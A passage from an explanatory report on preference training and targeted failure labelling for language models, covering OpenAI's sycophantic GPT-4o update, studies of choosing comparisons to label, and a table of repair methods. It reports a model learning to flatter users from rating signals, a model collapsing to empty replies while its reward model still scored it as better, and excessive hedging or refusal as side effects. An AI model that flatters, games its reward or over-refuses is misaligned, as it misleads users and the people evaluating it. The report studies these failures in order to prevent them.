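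Giving the ratings signal more weight can teach a model to flatter, even if the main signal stays the same and favours honesty. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply three points above a flattering one, while the ratings signal scores the flattering one five points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the frank reply wins by 1.4 points. At equal weights, the flattering reply wins by one point.

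The update had passed OpenAI's tests. It generally scored well on standard benchmarks, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Experienced staff at OpenAI also talk to each new model before release, and some said this one felt slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had not asked these staff to look for it and had no release test that measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

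The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new training signal. If people tend to like flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both. With a larger trial, OpenAI would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but still would not have learned that they liked it for its flattery.

The staff testers' work was closer to failure labelling, since they read replies and looked for anything wrong. But a feeling that a model is "off" is hard to train on or to weigh against favourable numbers. If someone had identified the specific behaviour behind it, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, the testers could have written prompts to provoke that behaviour and counted how often it occurred in the old and new versions.

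OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process and will treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if trials with users go well. It also plans to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. It said it would also revise how it uses feedback in training to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

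Both accounts come from the company responsible, and neither gives figures. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Quick ratings from users are also a cruder signal than rankings by trained contractors, so the case is stronger evidence against treating approval as a measure of quality than against careful comparisons.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

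The AdaTest and CoAlign experiments did not include preference training, so they cannot show which approach is better. They involved repairing classifiers, which have a fixed set of answers and little need for comparisons between replies. The closest evidence comes from experiments that test two versions of preference training with the same number of labels, one using randomly chosen comparisons and the other using deliberately chosen ones.

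In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing pairs of replies deliberately rather than at random. They used DPO to train four models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on replies the models wrote during training. At each step, a model wrote several replies to each prompt, and another model judged selected pairs of them. One version picked the pairs at random. The other first chose the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of replies whose estimated rewards were furthest apart.

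On general instructions, with GPT-5 as the judge, the model trained on random pairs beat its starting version in 54.7% of comparisons, while the model trained on chosen pairs did so in only 49.0%. Choosing pairs also lengthened each step from 9 seconds to 181. The extra time could still be worthwhile if it saved hours of human labelling, but here it saved none.

Choosing pairs instead of drawing them at random sometimes protected a model from collapse. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with a weak reward model, its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 12 percentage points with random pairs and 0.4 with chosen ones. But each average covers only three runs, and the results varied greatly between runs. With the same reward model, Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern on general instructions, losing an average of 9 points with chosen pairs and gaining 1 with random ones.

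The problem with GPT-4o's trial appeared in an extreme form when Gemma-2B was trained with a different reward model. Its replies got shorter until it gave empty replies to all 16 sampled prompts. The reward model still scored it above its starting version more than 70% of the time, so a developer looking only at that figure would have thought the training was working.

The rule for choosing pairs may explain part of the null result. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method that also favoured pairs with a large gap in estimated reward, and it did worse than random selection on Llama-2. They suggest that such pairs are useful early in training, when the estimates are often wrong and a label can correct them. Later, the model usually ranks them correctly already, so a label adds little.

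Lin and colleagues' own method favours pairs that would change the model in different ways from the pairs already labelled. It chose 50 of 3,000 pairs each round. They report that it beat random selection across three models and two tasks, but show the sizes of the gains only in charts. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the final replies, so the experiment has the same weakness as the others that test a model with the judge that labelled its training data.

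Asghari and colleagues choose pairs to label by a different rule. Their reward model has 100 small components that each estimate how likely a person is to prefer one reply to the other. The language model writes sixteen replies to a prompt, and the system chooses the pair on which the components' estimates vary most. If all 100 estimate 50%, the replies are probably about equally good, and a label would be close to random. If half estimate 10% and half estimate 90%, a label will show which half is wrong.

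One example prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least useful pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most useful was "positive" and "Neutral.", because a person's choice between them would settle the right answer.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary preference training on 200,000. But ordinary training collected all its comparisons from the starting model, while the new method kept updating the model and collecting comparisons of its latest replies. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updated continuously but picked pairs at random, and it also did much better than ordinary training. They show its results only as a curve, so the tenfold saving cannot be credited to choosing pairs alone. A large reward model trained on real human feedback judged the comparisons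 in place of people.

They predict that the saving will grow to a thousandfold, so that one million labels would achieve what otherwise takes a billion. This is only a projection, made by extending the fitted curves to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they tested.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain from a method that looks more like failure labelling. The method searches for mistakes in labels that another model supplied.

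1. GPT-4o labels every comparison in the data set, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The system looks for comparisons where the reward model disagrees with GPT-4o's label. It reverses the label where the disagreement is strongest and sends less clear cases to people.
3. The reward model trains again. People's labels now count several times over, and the system leaves out comparisons whose GPT-4o labels look doubtful.
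4. The search repeats with the new reward model, for up to five rounds.

People labelled 6% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a set of assistant conversations, and 7% of those in TL;DR, a set of summaries. For the random version, people labelled the same number of randomly chosen comparisons, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. Xu and colleagues then trained a model on each set of labels and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each model's replies with the starting model's.

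| Wins against the starting model (%) | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues: general instructions, GPT-5 as judge | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Oh and colleagues: general instructions, GPT-5-mini as judge | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| Xu and colleagues: assistant conversations | 52.5 | 58.1 |
| Xu and colleagues: summaries | 59.8 | 62.3 |

The chosen labels did better than having people label everything, which gave 55.7% on the conversations and 60.2% on the summaries. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their filtering, since people's labels also contain errors.

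The filtering and extra weight also complicate the comparison with random labels, which were used without them. On the conversations, the full method raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. Without the filtering and extra weight, accuracy reached only 75.8%, although people were still labelling comparisons that the search had picked out. Finding the right cases was not enough because a few corrections had little effect while thousands of wrong labels remained in the training data.

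*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) constructs a case in which choosing prompts uniformly at random provably produces a suboptimal model. Oh and colleagues suggest that such cases may be uncommon when training modern models, because these models already contain so much knowledge that most comparisons of their own replies are informative.

These experiments don't directly test searching for one user's failures, because they selected comparisons for how informative they would be to a model. They also measured average quality over many kinds of prompt. In the invented example, fixing every missing warning would change only one reply in 2,000. A test with 1,000 ordinary prompts would include about five questions about medicines and would probably not show any improvement.

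Random comparisons are a sensible default for improving general quality, and developers should have strong evidence for a complicated selection rule before adopting it. For a rare failure that someone can already describe, the arithmetic supports a directed search, but the evidence that the resulting repairs work comes from the separate experiments in earlier sections.

### Broad training first, repairs afterwards

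Developers often use the two methods in sequence because random comparisons become less useful for a given behaviour as the model improves. Before broad training, the chatbot in the example might leave out the warning half the time, and 75 of the 150 comparisons about medicines would then pair a good reply with a failing one. That number falls to 27 at a failure rate of 10% and to 3 at 1%, so collecting more broad comparisons would be a very slow way to remove the last failures.

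Searching for particular failures is also a poor way to start. Almost any output of GPT-3 without fine-tuning would count as a failure for someone who wanted an assistant, so looking for unusual ones would help little. Broad training afterwards would also change the model so much that many early repairs could become unnecessary or stop working.

Training in sequence must still protect what the model already does well. Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into their reinforcement learning for this reason, much as AdaTest's users mixed in original data when they fixed failures. Sparrow's developers rewarded general preference and rule-following in the same run instead of in sequence, so the model could not score well simply by refusing to answer.

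Developers usually have to repeat the cycle of finding and labelling failures. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new training that could undo an earlier repair. Saved failures can serve as regression tests for the next version, which is the purpose of the sycophancy tests OpenAI promised after April 2025.

### The cases side by side

The table compares preference training with the main cases from earlier sections. The tasks differ too much for the label counts to measure efficiency. GATE and EvalGen needed very few labels partly because they did not retrain the model, and the automated researchers needed no human labels during their search because existing benchmarks supplied the scores.

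| Case | Kind and number of labels | Who gives them | Breadth of effect | Known side effects | Evidence on generative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training: InstructGPT | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts; rankings for 33,000 | About 40 contractors | Most kinds of request | Lower scores on some public tests; excessive hedging | Strong: raters preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time |
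| AdaTest | Tests with expected answers; about 42 to 56 per topic | One user | One topic and some related ones | Up to one point lost on ordinary data | Found failures in text generation and translation; no repairs |
| CoAlign | Correct answers for a concept; 60 in the review test | One user per concept | One concept at a time | Broke 7 of 50 disputed cases when concepts conflicted; AdaTest data broke 24 | None |
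| Redwood Research | Injurious or harmless; about 19,000 passages from searches | Paid contractors | One rule | No clear loss from the added examples | Filtered a story generator without retraining it |
| Sparrow | More than 14,000 annotated conversations | Paid participants | 23 rules, plus general preference | Slightly stronger gender stereotypes | Broke a rule in 8% of deliberate attempts |
| GATE | Answers to five minutes of questions | One user | Predictions of that user's judgements | Questions can dwell on one subject | Tested predictions; no repairs |
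| EvalGen | Good or bad; 16 outputs per task | One developer | Checks for one product | Checks failed 10% to 39% of good outputs | Checked generated text; no retraining |
| C3PO | One sentence of feedback | One user; models write the examples | Prompts where the feedback applies | Some spread to other prompts | Repaired one small chatbot |
| Intervention labels | Corrections to an agent's decision to ask or act | A fixed rule, checked against one person's labels | One decision | Some agents stopped asking useful questions | Repaired small agents in a toy office |
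| Automated researchers | Benchmark scores; no new human labels during the search | People choose the failures; agents choose the repairs | One failure at a time, across several benchmarks | Instruction-following scores fell in all ten repairs | Closed 26% to 96% of the gap in small models |
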